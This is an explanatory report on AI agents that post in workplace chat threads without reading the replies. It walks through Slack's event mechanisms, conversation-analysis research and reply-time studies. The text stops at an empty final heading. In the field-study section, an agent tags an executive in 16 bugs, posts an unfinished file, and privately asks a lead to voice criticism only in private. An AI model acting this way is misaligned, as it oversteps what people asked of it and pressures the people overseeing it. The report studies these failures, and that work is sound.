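# AI agents that post in shared threads and do not read the replies

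## How an agent can post in a thread and never see the replies

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running code, changing settings and sending messages. During 2026, more and more agents began doing some of this work where colleagues talk to each other, mainly in chat services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. These services divide conversation into channels, which are shared rooms. A message in a channel and the replies beneath it form a thread, which everyone in the channel can read.

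An agent can post in a thread and stop running a minute later, with nothing set up to restart it when somebody replies. Whether it restarts depends on settings chosen beforehand by its operator, the person or team that gave it its task and controls those settings. The agent's colleagues, meaning everyone else in the thread who is affected by its posts but doesn't run it, usually can't see the settings.

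The products arrived quickly in 2026. In April OpenAI launched agents that a whole team can share; OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes one that answers employees' questions in Slack channels and files tickets. In May Salesforce, which owns Slack, announced that Slack's interface for outside AI programs had passed a million active users within six weeks of launch, according to CRN's *Salesforce Q1 FY2027 Earnings*. On June 23 Anthropic released a test version of Claude Tag, an agent that users call into a thread by typing "@Claude", according to Reuters' *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026). On August 20 Slack opened shared channels for coding agents from several companies, Nuñez (2026) reported in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*. On September 29 OpenAI introduced agents for "ongoing responsibilities", according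 to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Holt (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* that ChatGPT was coming to Slack and Teams. These launch dates and one vendor's usage figure show how available such agents became, but not how many post in threads on a working day.

### A running example

In this invented case, Dana is an engineer at a company that takes card payments, and she runs an agent that looks for billing faults.

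- **10:00** The agent posts in a public channel that the retry job, a program that re-attempts failed payments, is causing double charges. It will switch the job off at 17:00 unless there is a problem.
- **10:01** The agent's session ends.
- **10:40** Priya replies in the thread that the job also issues refunds.
- **Soon afterwards** Tom reads both messages and assumes the matter is in hand. He writes nothing.
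- **17:00** A scheduled task switches the job off, and the refunds stop along with the double charges.

No program malfunctioned here. Each one did what its settings provide for.

### From the post to the reply

A session is one continuous run of an agent, after which it does nothing until something starts it again. Sessions end because a language model produces output only when a program calls it with some input, and no process is reading anything between calls. Slack's *Developing an agent*, a guide for programmers, describes the run as a cycle in which the agent receives input, reasons, calls tools and delivers output. The cycle then ends, and a new one starts with a trigger, which is an event such as a mention of the agent's name, a reply or a scheduled time.

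Slack uses "session" for a whole conversation with an agent. A session's status is "processing" while the agent works and "suspended" when the agent needs input from the user. The developer is supposed to set the status to "active" when the agent has finished and could take another prompt, so an "active" agent in Slack's sense is idle. From here on, this report uses "session" to mean a single run.

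At 10:00, Dana's agent sends its message to Slack. Slack stores the message, displays it in the channel and gives it a timestamp, which also serves as its identifier because no other message in that channel has the same one. The timestamp is worth keeping because a later session needs it, along with the channel's identifier, to find the thread again. The session closes at 10:01, after the agent has delivered its output and left an instruction with a scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times.

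Slack stores and displays Priya's 10:40 reply in the same way, and her colleagues can read it at once. The agent receives it only if the developer has set up an event subscription, a standing request that Slack notify the agent's server whenever a certain kind of event happens. "When you use the Events API, Slack calls you," as Slack's *The Events API* puts it. If the developer never subscribed to that kind of event, Slack sends no notice. Even with a subscription, the server receives only events that the bot, or the users who authorised the app, could see for themselves.

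Suppose the subscription exists. Slack's guide then has five steps, and in the example they go like this:

1. Priya posts her reply, which matches the subscription.
2. The agent's server receives a structured description of it.
3. The server acknowledges receipt.
4. The developer's code determines what to do about it.
5. The server carries that out, for instance by starting a session in which the agent writes an answer.

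The acknowledgement is sent before anything has processed the reply. Slack recommends that developers confirm receipt as fast as they can, put the event in a queue and process it separately. Every reply can therefore be recorded as delivered even if the agent never considered any objections. The guide even lists doing nothing as an option for the developer at step four.

A second gap is easier to overlook. The description that arrives at step two contains Priya's words, her user number, the channel and the time, but not the post she was answering. A new session that starts from her sentence alone has only the information that some job also issues refunds, which isn't enough to connect it with a shutdown at 17:00. The developer has to have stored the earlier context, or has to fetch the thread's older messages and choose which of them go into the model's input. Slack provides a request for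 fetching them.

### Five ways to connect an agent to a thread

Slack notifies people separately. People normally follow a thread and are notified of new replies if they started it, wrote in it or were mentioned in it. When the agent posts under its own name, none of these applies to Dana, so she follows the thread only if she chose to. The table applies this to Priya's reply.

| Arrangement | What starts the agent again | Who gets notice of Priya's reply |
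|---|---|---|
| One-way posting hook | Nothing in the channel | People who follow the thread |
| Assistant posting through Dana's account | A subscription under Dana's authorisation, if the developer made one | Most likely Dana; the assistant only with that subscription |
| Bot woken by mentions | A message that names the bot | People who follow the thread; the bot only if Priya names it |
| Bot subscribed to channel messages | Any new message, thread replies included | The bot, usually within seconds, and people who follow the thread |
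| Agent on a timer | The clock | People who follow the thread; the agent at its next run, if that run reads the thread |

The simplest arrangement is what Slack calls an incoming webhook, a secret web address that belongs to one user and one channel. A program sends text to the address, and the text appears in the channel under a name and icon that the program can't change. According to Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks*, the program gets back "ok" but no timestamp, so it can't identify its own message. It also can't delete the message. To reply in the message's thread, the developer must first find the timestamp by subscribing to events, searching, or going through the channel's history. An agent that has just a webhook could respond to Priya only by chance, in another message to the channel.

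That's fine for many purposes. An older Slack messaging guide recommends hooks for notifications, and a notice that last night's backup succeeded needs no answer. But Dana's agent wrote "unless there is a problem", which asked for replies that a hook can't receive. Microsoft's documentation for an earlier version of its tools for building Teams bots describes a setting that declares a bot notification-only, after which users can neither message nor mention it. With that setting, Priya would have learned as soon as she tried that she couldn't address the bot. Slack's hook gives her no such hint, because its message looks like any other post from an app.

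A personal assistant can instead post through its user's account. The older Slack guide has two permissions for sending messages, one for writing as a bot and one for writing as a user. With the second, the 10:00 post appears under Dana's name, and Slack presumably treats Priya's reply as a reply to Dana and notifies her. Of the five arrangements, this one is the most likely to get the objection to a person who can act on it. But it depends entirely on Dana, who may be in meetings until five or may dismiss a notification about a thread she doesn't remember starting.

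The assistant can also receive replies, because a user's authorisation lets it subscribe to what that user can see. But according to Slack's guide, when several people in a company have authorised the same app and can all see a message, Slack sends one event naming only one of them. The developer has to make a separate request to learn who the others are. If Tom uses the same brand of assistant as Dana, Priya's reply might arrive with Tom's name attached, and code that skipped the extra request would pass it to his assistant but not to Dana's.

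One familiar kind of bot runs only when someone mentions it. Its developer subscribes to a single kind of event, which Slack's *app_mention event* defines as covering only messages that directly mention the bot. Priya replied under the agent's post without typing its name, so Slack sent no event. If the bot isn't in the channel, even a mention produces no event unless Priya accepts Slack's offer to invite the bot. Direct messages to the bot don't count as mentions, so the developer needs another subscription to receive them.

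Vendors often make this mode, called mention-only, the default. Workato's *Channel support* documents it for the company's agents, which it calls "genies". By default, a genie ignores every message that doesn't mention it, both in the channel and in threads. When somebody mentions it again, it receives the messages posted since the previous mention. Priya's objection would have gone unread at first, but if Tom had mentioned the agent at 11:00, even about something else, the new session would have had her reply in its input. If a second message triggers the genie while it is still working on the first, it replies only that it is still working, and the second message stays queued until somebody writes again.

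A product that advertises responding to mentions may also act without one. Reuters reports that Claude Tag can flag relevant updates across an organisation without anyone asking, which it couldn't do if a mention were its only trigger. Products differ a good deal in when they read a channel and when they stop.

In the fourth arrangement, which is closest to what a colleague might imagine, the bot subscribes to a channel's messages and its server receives all of them, whether or not they contain the bot's name. Slack's *message.channels event* does this for public channels. According to Slack's *message event*, private channels, direct messages and group messages each need their own subscription, so a bot that receives every message in a public channel may get nothing from the private one where people are discussing the same incident. Subscriptions are set by type of channel, not by thread,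 so a developer who wants only the replies to the agent's own posts has to receive every message and write code to pick those replies out.

In two commercial products, a setting determines which messages an agent responds to. Workato's alternative to its default is "Every message posted", which makes the genie respond to each new message and to everything anyone writes in the resulting thread. Dust, another vendor of workplace agents, lets an administrator choose whether the agent responds to all messages, including thread replies, or only to top-level posts. With the second setting, the agent would answer Priya if she posted a new message in the channel but ignore the same message in the thread, where it belongs. In both of Dust's modes the agent ignores messages from bots, so Dana's agent would have skipped the objection if Priya had asked her own agent to post it.

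Subscribing every agent to all messages would let them see the replies, but each message would then trigger processing, and an agent that answers every message is a nuisance anywhere except a help desk. Workato recommends this setting for support channels, where people expect an answer to every message. An agent could receive everything and answer rarely, but somebody has to write the rule for when it answers, and with a bad rule it can receive an objection and still not respond.

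Delivery can also fail. Slack counts an attempt as failed if the server doesn't respond within three seconds. It retries almost immediately, then after one minute and after five minutes, and by default it then gives up. If the server behind Dana's agent was down from 10:35 to 11:00, Slack would not have delivered Priya's reply to the agent, although everyone else could still see it in the thread. An optional setting adds hourly retries for 24 hours, and with it the reply would have arrived before noon. When more than 95 percent of deliveries to an app fail within an hour, Slack can suspend the app's event subscriptions, though it exempts apps that receive fewer than a thousand events an hour. It emails the app's creator and owner about the suspension, but not the other people in the thread.

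The remaining option is to run the agent on a schedule, as OpenAI's workspace agents can do in addition to responding to requests in Slack. A scheduled run needs no event subscription because the agent can fetch the thread when it starts, provided that an earlier session saved the thread's address and the agent has permission to read the channel. People who follow the thread are notified of replies as usual, but the agent receives none until its next run.

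Whether a timed run takes account of replies depends largely on what the run is for. A timed check-in starts a session whose job is to read what has happened since the last one. The 17:00 task in the example is a timed action. It may be a bare command to disable the retry job, in which case no language model runs and nothing can take account of a reply. Or it may start a new session with an instruction to disable the job. The agent in that session could read the thread first, and a careful one might, but it has little reason to if the instruction includes the decision without the condition.

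An hourly check-in would have found Priya's reply at 11:00. A single check at 16:59 would have taken little effort and still saved the refunds, but Priya would have spent the whole day not knowing whether her message had reached anyone. A daily check-in at nine in the morning would have found the reply sixteen hours after the job ran.

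## Why a post creates an expectation of a reply

Priya can't see the agent's settings, so when she waits for an answer, she is relying on what people usually do after a colleague objects to something they said. Sociologists and psychologists have studied such habits since the 1960s, and philosophers have described the obligations a person takes on by making a claim. Nearly all of this work is about people, so separate evidence is needed on whether colleagues expect the same of an agent.

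### Turns that come in pairs

In *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968), the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff studied how about 500 telephone calls to and from a police department began. In all but one, the person who picked up the phone spoke first. In the exception, someone at the American Red Cross lifted the receiver and said nothing for a second, and the police officer who was calling said "Hello." Schegloff used this call to find a rule that covers all the calls. A ringing phone is a summons, like calling someone's name or tapping them on the shoulder, and a summons requires an answer. The officer's "Hello" was a second summons, which he made because the first got no answer.

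Schegloff's term for the link between a summons and its answer is conditional relevance. One item is conditionally relevant on another if three things hold:

- Once the first has occurred, people can expect the second.
- If the second comes, they hear it as a response to the first.
- If it doesn't come, they notice that it is missing.

Many things fail to happen at any point in a conversation, but Schegloff calls only a few of them "officially absent". When the answer to a summons is absent in this sense, the summoner has good reason to try again, though Schegloff's impression is that people stop after three to five attempts.

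Schegloff lists challenges among the things people answer, along with questions, letters and roll calls. Priya's message is a challenge, since it gives a reason not to switch the job off. Nobody would have remarked on the agent's silence at 10:39, but her message at 10:40 gives it something to answer.

Pairs differ in how much delay they tolerate. A summons needs an answer at once, and "Yes?" ten minutes after somebody called your name no longer counts as one. The answer to a question can come later, even after other talk. In Schegloff's example, X asks whether Y has seen Jim yet. Y asks if Jim is in town, learns that he got in yesterday, and only then says no. The "no" still answers the original question. This tolerance lets pairs work in a thread, where an answer may come hours later and below several other messages. It also makes a missing answer harder to spot, because it is never clear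 exactly when the answer has failed to come.

A summons also obligates both parties. The summoner has to speak again, if only to say "never mind", and the person who answered has to keep listening. In Schegloff's example, a mother calls her son in to dinner. If she just shouts that dinner is ready, he can later claim he didn't hear. If she calls his name first and he answers "Yes?", that excuse is much harder to use. Typing an agent's name in a channel looks like this kind of summons. By the standards people apply to each other, an agent that responds has agreed to listen to whatever comes next.

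### Who has to speak next

In a channel with forty members, it isn't enough to know that an answer is due. Somebody in particular has to give it. Harvey Sacks, Schegloff and Gail Jefferson wrote the standard rules for how people in conversation settle this. They apply at each point where the current speaker could stop:

1. If the speaker has selected someone to go next, that person has the right and the obligation to speak, and nobody else does.
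2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on, and the rules apply again at the next stopping point.

The meaning of a silence therefore depends on whether the speaker has selected someone to reply. In the lecture slides *Conversation Structure*, Kruijff-Korbayová (2005) uses the term "significant silence" only when the speaker has selected someone and that person says nothing. If the speaker selected nobody, the silence is a gap, or a lapse if no one continues, and no particular person is at fault.

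In *Pauses and Response Latencies*, Kalman, Ravid and colleagues (2006) adapted the rules of conversational turn-taking to written exchanges. If the sender selects a recipient, that recipient must respond "as soon as is practicable", and the others may respond too. If the sender selects nobody, any recipient may reply, but none has to.

Priya typed no name, but she wrote directly beneath the agent's post, so most people would presumably take her to be addressing whoever had posted it. She can reasonably believe that the agent is now obliged to reply, but software in mention-only mode treats her message as addressed to no one. Tom's behaviour makes sense on her reading of the thread, because if the agent has to answer, he is free to stay out of it.

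A message that several people could answer is also less likely to get an answer. *Online Pauses and Silence* (Kalman and Rafaeli, 2011) cites a survey by Dabbish and colleagues in which email with several recipients was less likely to receive a response. The university staff and students surveyed judged that 35 percent of their incoming email required a response.

### How people show that a message got through

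An answer also shows the sender that the message arrived and made sense. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) call the process by which people establish this "grounding". In a conversation they quote, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Although Alan had already uttered his question, he succeeded in asking it only when Barbara showed that she understood it.

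Each contribution to a conversation therefore has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence that they understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Until then, the listener may not have noticed the words, may have noticed them but not heard them properly, or may have heard them but not understood them. Priya can't tell which of these has happened. The server's automatic receipt doesn't help her, because it goes to Slack.

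According to Clark and Brennan, people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an acknowledgement ("mm" or a nod), a next turn that fits the previous one, or continued attention. Clark and Brennan reject the idea that people assume they have been understood unless someone complains, because we would then often accept things with little justification. The phrase "unless there is a problem" in the agent's post relies on that assumption.

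The evidence people can use depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have, such as letting the parties see each other, keeping turns in sequence, and keeping messages available for rereading. Face-to-face conversation has six of these properties. Email has the other two, because people can reread messages and revise them before sending. A workplace thread is closer to email than to speech.

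| In spoken conversation | In a written thread |
|---|---|
| A question or challenge makes an answer due | Still true, though the answer may come hours later and below other messages |
| A summons needs an answer at once | Weaker, because people are often away from the screen |
| The person whom the speaker selects must respond | Still true, but it is harder to tell whom a message selects |
| One person speaks at a time | No longer true; several people can write at once, on several topics |
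| Listeners show attention by looking and nodding | Lost; nobody can see who is reading |
| Listeners say "mm" or "yes" at the right moment | Possible with an emoji or a short message, with looser timing |
| A fitting next turn shows understanding | Still true, and now most of the evidence there is |

People in a thread can't see who is paying attention, and this matters most when the agent that posted has stopped running. Its post looks the same whether or not any process is reading the replies, so Priya had no way to tell that the agent wouldn't read her objection. In a meeting, she would have seen that it was absent and kept her objection for someone who was there.

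People who exchange written messages know that they lack this evidence, and they make up for it. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two people, Don and Michael, who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. They may need several messages before they can treat the plan as settled, and if no reply comes, Don may telephone. Priya can't do the same, because the agent posted under its own name and she doesn't know whom to call.

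Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to keep their joint effort low, so they say no more than they expect the other person to need. Priya's one sentence about refunds is an example. Anyone who has just read the post above it can understand it, but it is nearly useless to a new session that receives nothing else.

### The duty to defend a claim

Priya expects the agent either to explain why her objection doesn't matter or to change its plan, so a thumbs-up would hardly satisfy her. The philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion helps explain why. On his view, someone who asserts that something is so takes on a responsibility for that claim. Drawing on Brandom and others, Williams and Bayne (2024) write in *Chatting with Bots* that people expect an adult who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, give reasons for it, avoid blatantly contradicting it a moment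 later, and retract it if it proves unsupported.

The philosopher Guido Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, stresses that speakers owe reasons for their claims to particular people. Someone who tells a friend about a bank's Sunday opening hours owes that friend a good reason for the claim, but normally doesn't owe one to the community at large. A post in a public channel presumably creates the same obligation to everyone it addresses, including Priya.

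Other theories of assertion require less of the speaker. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, list several rules that philosophers have proposed, such as asserting something only if it is true, only if one has warrant for it, or only if one knows it. None of these rules, taken alone, requires the speaker to answer questions about the assertion afterward. That requirement comes from the view of assertion as a commitment.

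Priya questioned the agent's plan to switch off the retry job, along with its unstated claim that doing so would cause no other harm. She did not dispute that the job was causing double charges. The agent could defend its plan by saying, for example, that another program issues those refunds as well. To withdraw the plan, it would leave the job running, or at least say that it was reconsidering.

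### Whether an agent can owe anything

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can make assertions. If it can't, it can't have a duty to defend them. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion in *AI assertion*. The system must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think a language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, while a model further trained for correctness may meet the first but fails the second.

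Butlin and Viebahn's argument depends on what counts as a sanction. As Williams and Bayne summarise it, people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their reports, yet it seems odd to say that the thermometer asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it, because nothing is at stake for it. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that present chatbots are any different, since chatbots have no interests of their own. If colleagues stopped trusting Dana's agent, Dana would be worse off and the vendor might be too, but on this argument the agent would not be.

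On the other side, Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots are useful because they are informative often enough, and that people distinguish a chatbot's factual statements from the fiction it writes on request. Chatbots also behave much as asserters do. When a user challenges them, they defend what they said, give reasons or take it back, and advanced ones do so "to an impressive degree", though far from perfectly. But a system can only respond this way if it receives the challenge. The model behind Dana's agent might well have given Priya a good answer, but nothing started it again, so it neither defended its statement nor took it back. Whether an agent behaves like an asserter therefore depends on how the operator has set it up as well as on the model.

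Several philosophers look for a position between saying that chatbots make assertions and saying that they don't. Williams and Bayne draw on how children learn to assert, and propose that some chatbots are "proto-asserters", borderline cases of the ability to assert. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats exchanges with chatbots as make-believe in which the outputs are literally meaningless, though people can still learn from them, somewhat as they learn from scientific instruments. Cappelen and Dever suspect that existing theories of assertion are too closely tied to human beings, and expect that a more abstract notion could fit machines. Williams and Bayne reply that nobody has yet worked out such a notion or shown that it is better than the existing ones.

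Perhaps the duty falls on the operator. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with persons or companies, or with nobody. He compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and is answerable for the request even though she makes it. Williams and Bayne object that there is an obvious person behind the speech in such cases, but not in a typical chatbot conversation.

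Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple purchases, where a voice assistant is only a way of ordering from Amazon. He denies that it covers conversation with a system that keeps learning after the sale. In his example, an owner tells a future assistant to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and explain that the assistant is still learning. The owner wants somebody to answer for the failure, and Löhr argues that no human is the right person.

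The proxy view is more convincing for Dana's agent than for these chatbots, because Dana gave the agent its task, can change its settings, and is responsible for the work it posted about. Her position is similar to that of the father in Nickel's story. Still, she may never have read the sentence Priya objected to, and Slack didn't notify her of the objection, so she may owe Priya an answer without knowing it.

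Priya expects a reply even though philosophers haven't settled whether an agent has intentions or a reputation to lose. Schegloff's summons can be a telephone's ring, and a telephone has neither. But a person is making the call, and a colleague who reads an agent's post may assume that a person is behind it too.

### How long people wait

The rules for written turns require a reply as soon as practicable, but they do not specify when a missing reply becomes a silence. To look for an answer, Kalman and colleagues measured the time between each message and its reply in three large collections. The first contained replies that 144 employees of the energy company Enron sent between 1998 and 2002, from emails that became public after a federal investigation. The second came from a university's course discussion forums, which had 8,830 active members. The third came from Google Answers, a website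 where approved responders answered questions for money.

| Collection | Replies | Mean wait | Replies within the mean | Ten times the mean | Replies within that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 15,815 | 28.76 hours | 86% | about 12 days | 97% |
| University forums | 115,416 | 23.52 hours | 80% | about 10 days | 99% |
| Google Answers | 40,072 | 1.58 hours | 84% | about 16 hours | 97% |

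Over 80 percent of replies can be faster than the mean because a few very late replies raise it. If nine replies take 10 minutes each and a tenth takes 310 minutes, the mean is 40 minutes, and nine of the ten replies are much faster than that.

In all three collections, the number of replies fell with waiting time roughly as a power law, *y* = *ax*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *x* is the wait, *y* is the number of replies with that wait, and *b* is between about −1.7 and −2.0. With those exponents, a wait ten times as long is roughly 50 to 100 times less common.

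Individuals followed the pattern a little more loosely. Of 74 Enron employees with more than 50 replies each, 70 sent at least 70 percent of them within their own mean reply time, and all 74 sent at least 96 percent within ten times that mean. Of 15 Google Answers responders, 14 met the 70 percent threshold and all 15 met the 96 percent threshold. From this, Kalman and colleagues derived a general rule that at least 70 percent of replies come within the mean reply time and at most 4 percent come after ten times the mean. They proposed defining online silence as the absence of a reply after ten times the mean.

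They also concluded that someone still waiting at that point can be more than 95 percent confident that no reply will come. This doesn't follow, because they counted only messages that eventually received a reply. Suppose people answer half of 1,000 messages, and 4 percent of the answers come after the ten-times point. Then 500 messages never get an answer and 20 get a late one, so a person still waiting has a 20 in 520 chance of getting a reply, or about 4 percent. If people answer 900 of the 1,000, 100 messages never get an answer and 36 get a late one, and the chance rises to 36 in 136, or about 26 percent. With 4 percent of answers arriving late, the claim holds only where people answer fewer than about 57 percent of messages. The ten-times point is a sensible time to start wondering whether a reply will come, but silence at that point is weaker evidence against one among colleagues who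 nearly always reply.

People reply to email quickly even though it allows them to take their time. Kalman and colleagues suggest that people with too many messages either answer at once or put a message aside and rarely return to it. A quick reply is also one of the few ways to show care and attention in writing. Payment seems to speed up replies too, since the paid responders were more than ten times as fast as the others. Some late replies in the Enron collection include an apology, such as "sorry for the delay" after 16 days. People don't usually apologise for something that is only unusual, so the apologies suggest that the writers felt they had broken a rule.

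### What a late or missing reply does to the sender's standing

Kalman and Rafaeli directly tested what people expect, which reply times alone can't establish. Their participants were 55 MBA students at an Israeli university, with an average age of 36. Each read a short story in which they had interviewed Rafi, a candidate for sales team leader, and then emailed him to ask whether an earlier job had included managerial responsibility. Half of the story's six versions described Rafi as impressive and well suited to the job, and half as neither. He replied after one day, after two weeks, or not at all within a month. The researchers chose two weeks because it is just past the 12-day point in the Enron data. Participants then rated Rafi on seven-point scales.

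For the strong candidate, delay and silence both did damage:

| Average rating of the strong candidate | Reply after one day | Reply after two weeks | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How expected his behaviour was | 5.39 | 3.47 | 3.31 |
| Overall evaluation | 5.27 | 3.81 | 3.44 |
| Credibility | 5.41 | 4.06 | 4.30 |
| Receptivity and trust | 5.35 | 4.23 | 4.00 |

All of these drops were statistically significant. His attractiveness as someone to work with also fell, but not significantly. He was less attractive as someone to spend time with after a late reply than after no reply. Kalman and Rafaeli guess that an unexplained two-week delay is a clear slight, while silence could have an innocent explanation.

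Silence hurt the weak candidate less. Participants found it no more surprising than a prompt reply, and their overall evaluation of him hardly changed. Only the ratings of how warm, similar and trustworthy he seemed fell significantly, and only when he never replied. Across both kinds of candidate, excluding undecided participants, 57 percent would have recommended Rafi after a prompt answer and 19 percent after silence.

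Only about nine people judged each version, and the person they were judging was imaginary. Participants in the versions without a reply also didn't see a friendly email in which Rafi praised the office. That probably doesn't fully explain the lower ratings, since the strong candidate's ratings also fell in the two-week versions, which included the email. Reputation may also have a different effect in other settings. In an earlier experiment by Sheldon and colleagues, participants were more forgiving of a delay from a high-status partner. So it is hard to predict whether a well-regarded agent would lose more standing by not replying or be forgiven more easily.

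Kalman's dissertation, *Silence in text-based computer mediated communication* (2007), adds people's own accounts of the uncertainty and hurt feelings that unanswered emails caused. The uncertainty is the more practical problem for Priya, who has to decide whether to do something else before 17:00.

### The numbers for Priya

Suppose people on Priya's team take 40 minutes on average to reply in a thread. By the ten-times rule, silence becomes notable after 400 minutes, or six hours and forty minutes. Priya wrote at 10:40, so she would first have reason to wonder about the silence at 17:20, twenty minutes after the refunds stopped.

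Now suppose the agent has been answering questions all week in about 20 seconds. By the same rule, it would seem silent after 200 seconds, a little past 10:43, and Priya would have had the rest of the day to find Dana. She chooses between the two figures based on what she has seen of this agent. If the 10:00 post was its first, she can judge only by the team's pace.

This extends a finding about people to a program, and the extension could fail. People's reply times have a long tail because people get busy, go on holiday and come back to old messages, but an agent's may be distributed quite differently. If an agent checks the thread every hour and answers everything it finds, objections that arrive at random moments wait between zero and 60 minutes, with a mean of 30. Only half of the answers come within the mean, far below the 70 percent that Kalman and colleagues found for people, and none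 come after an hour. The ten-times rule would have a colleague wait five hours, even though any answer would come within one. For an agent that answers in seconds or not at all, even 200 seconds may be too long. But a reply that Slack delivers only on its last standard retry would reach such an agent after more than five minutes, and by then the agent would already look silent.

### An agent that asked and did not react

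A complaint on a software vendor's user forum illustrates these expectations. A customer set up an IT help-desk agent, shared it with a Slack channel, and asked there, "How do I print?" Nothing happened. The customer asked again, this time calling the vendor's search app, and got an eyes emoji and a response in the thread. The agent asked the customer to confirm a step, but nothing happened when the customer did. The customer called the search app once more and repeated the confirmation, and the agent wrote about what it was supposed to be doing before it answered.

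Schegloff's account fits this closely. When the first question got no answer, the customer tried again with a stronger summons, as people do when an expected answer doesn't come. The eyes emoji served as the "Yes?" that commits whoever says it to keep listening.

In Schegloff's analysis, someone who asks a question has the right to speak again after hearing the answer, but often no obligation to. On their own, the agent's request and the customer's confirmation make a complete pair, so the agent could properly have stopped there. But the request came in the middle of another pair, like the question about whether Jim was in town. "How do I print?" was still unanswered, and the confirmation removed the last reason for not answering it, so the answer was now overdue. The customer also had no evidence that the agent had received the confirmation.

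A question and a request for confirmation were enough to make the customer expect a reply. Nobody had challenged a claim, so the duty to defend one didn't apply. The complaint gives no waiting times, so it can't be used to test the ten-times rule.

The likely cause is a setting like mention-only, since the customer complained of having to call the search app in every message. The customer had configured the agent, had built several Slack bots before, and knew that no person was on the other end, but still found the silence surprising. The customer at least knew to try again with the app's name, which Priya, who configured nothing, has no particular reason to think of.

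## Whether colleagues expect the same of an agent

The customer with the silent help-desk agent had set it up personally and still expected it to answer, but one complaint can't show how common that reaction is. Colleagues may treat an agent in a thread as a participant and expect it to answer objections, as a person would, or they may treat it as a tool, like a spreadsheet, and expect no reply.

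Priya might have been safer thinking of the agent as a tool than as a participant. She would wait for a participant to answer, but if she thought of the agent as a tool that can't answer, she would look for whoever runs it and might find Dana well before 17:00.

In experiments from the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people were polite to desktop computers and applied other social habits to them without thinking. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, cite a 2023 replication by Heyselaar in which people no longer did this. They take the result to mean that a plain computer no longer triggers social habits, and that an agent needs stronger cues to do so, such as a name and a place in a group chat. That may be right, but if the effect faded because people got used to computers, it may also fade as they get used to agents.

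### An agent in more than twenty teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting most like Priya's. More than 20 teams at a large technology company added an experimental agent, Team Agent, to their chats and shared documents. Over five months, people and the agent produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, and the agent gave over 11,000 responses. The agent had its own account. People could call it by tagging it, and it could also act unprompted, for example by filing a bug report or proposing a meeting. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that people would engage with it as a teammate.

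Those developers are among the paper's authors. The other authors study how people use technology. They joined after the deployment, had no part in designing the agent, and had sole control over recruiting participants, designing the study, analysing the data and framing the paper. The developers saw the findings and anonymised quotations but not the raw interviews. They reviewed the finished paper and contributed to its technical description of the agent. This arrangement made it hard for the developers to pick favourable quotations, though both groups work at Google.

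In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers. Four had used the agent for five months and four for only a week. The researchers deliberately chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't, so the number who held a given view doesn't indicate how common that view is.

The agent broke unwritten rules. It treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it cited old or speculative notes as if they were settled. It also flagged ordinary differences between drafts as errors. Developers on one team lost working time to notifications about its comments, which had piled up by the time they arrived in the morning. It tagged another team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When a participant told colleagues that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished file in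 the team's folder.

People disagreed about the agent's interruptions. One participant was glad when it suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting, while another found a similar suggestion a nuisance because it came during a healthy debate. A colleague of theirs pointed out that such an offer creates a "social obligation", because somebody has to turn down a meeting that nobody wanted. The offer and its reply are one of Schegloff's pairs, even though software made the offer. So people do carry over some conversational habits, but this one concerns what they owe the agent, and it doesn't follow that they think the agent owes them anything.

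Emoji reactions caused a subtler problem. People often react to a message with an emoji to show that they have seen it or that someone has dealt with it. Team Agent reacted with emoji too, and one participant said that people then had to work out what the reaction meant. Another said that when someone needed help and the agent only reacted with an emoji, there was a "bystander effect": "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it". Tom made the same assumption about the retry job. The bystander comment comes closest of anything in the interviews to showing that colleagues leave a matter to an agent, but it is one person's explanation of why other people stayed silent, and the researchers didn't check it against the chat logs.

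When the researchers asked whether Team Agent was a teammate, participants disagreed. One replied that teammates are human and the agent is not. Another team gave it a name and female pronouns. After an engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking to hear such criticism in private. "It has a feeling," a participant concluded. Other people had stopped paying attention to it, including one who learned early on not to trust it. Those who judged it by human standards didn't always use the same ones. According to one participant, people take time to explain things to a junior colleague who needs help, but when an agent needs help, they ask what value it is supposed to bring.

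The teams hadn't settled who was in charge of the agent either. An administrator on each team chose which files it could read by default, but several people could give it instructions, and one participant compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Some participants welcomed the agent's corrections when their work drifted from the plan, while others thought that only a manager should give feedback. Giving the agent feedback was contentious too. One participant explained that if you tell it to respond less, it answers "Sure", and you have no idea where its memory has changed. The reply showed only that the model had processed the message, whereas from a person it would be decent evidence that they had understood the instruction and would follow it beyond that conversation.

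### What workers want from people and from AI

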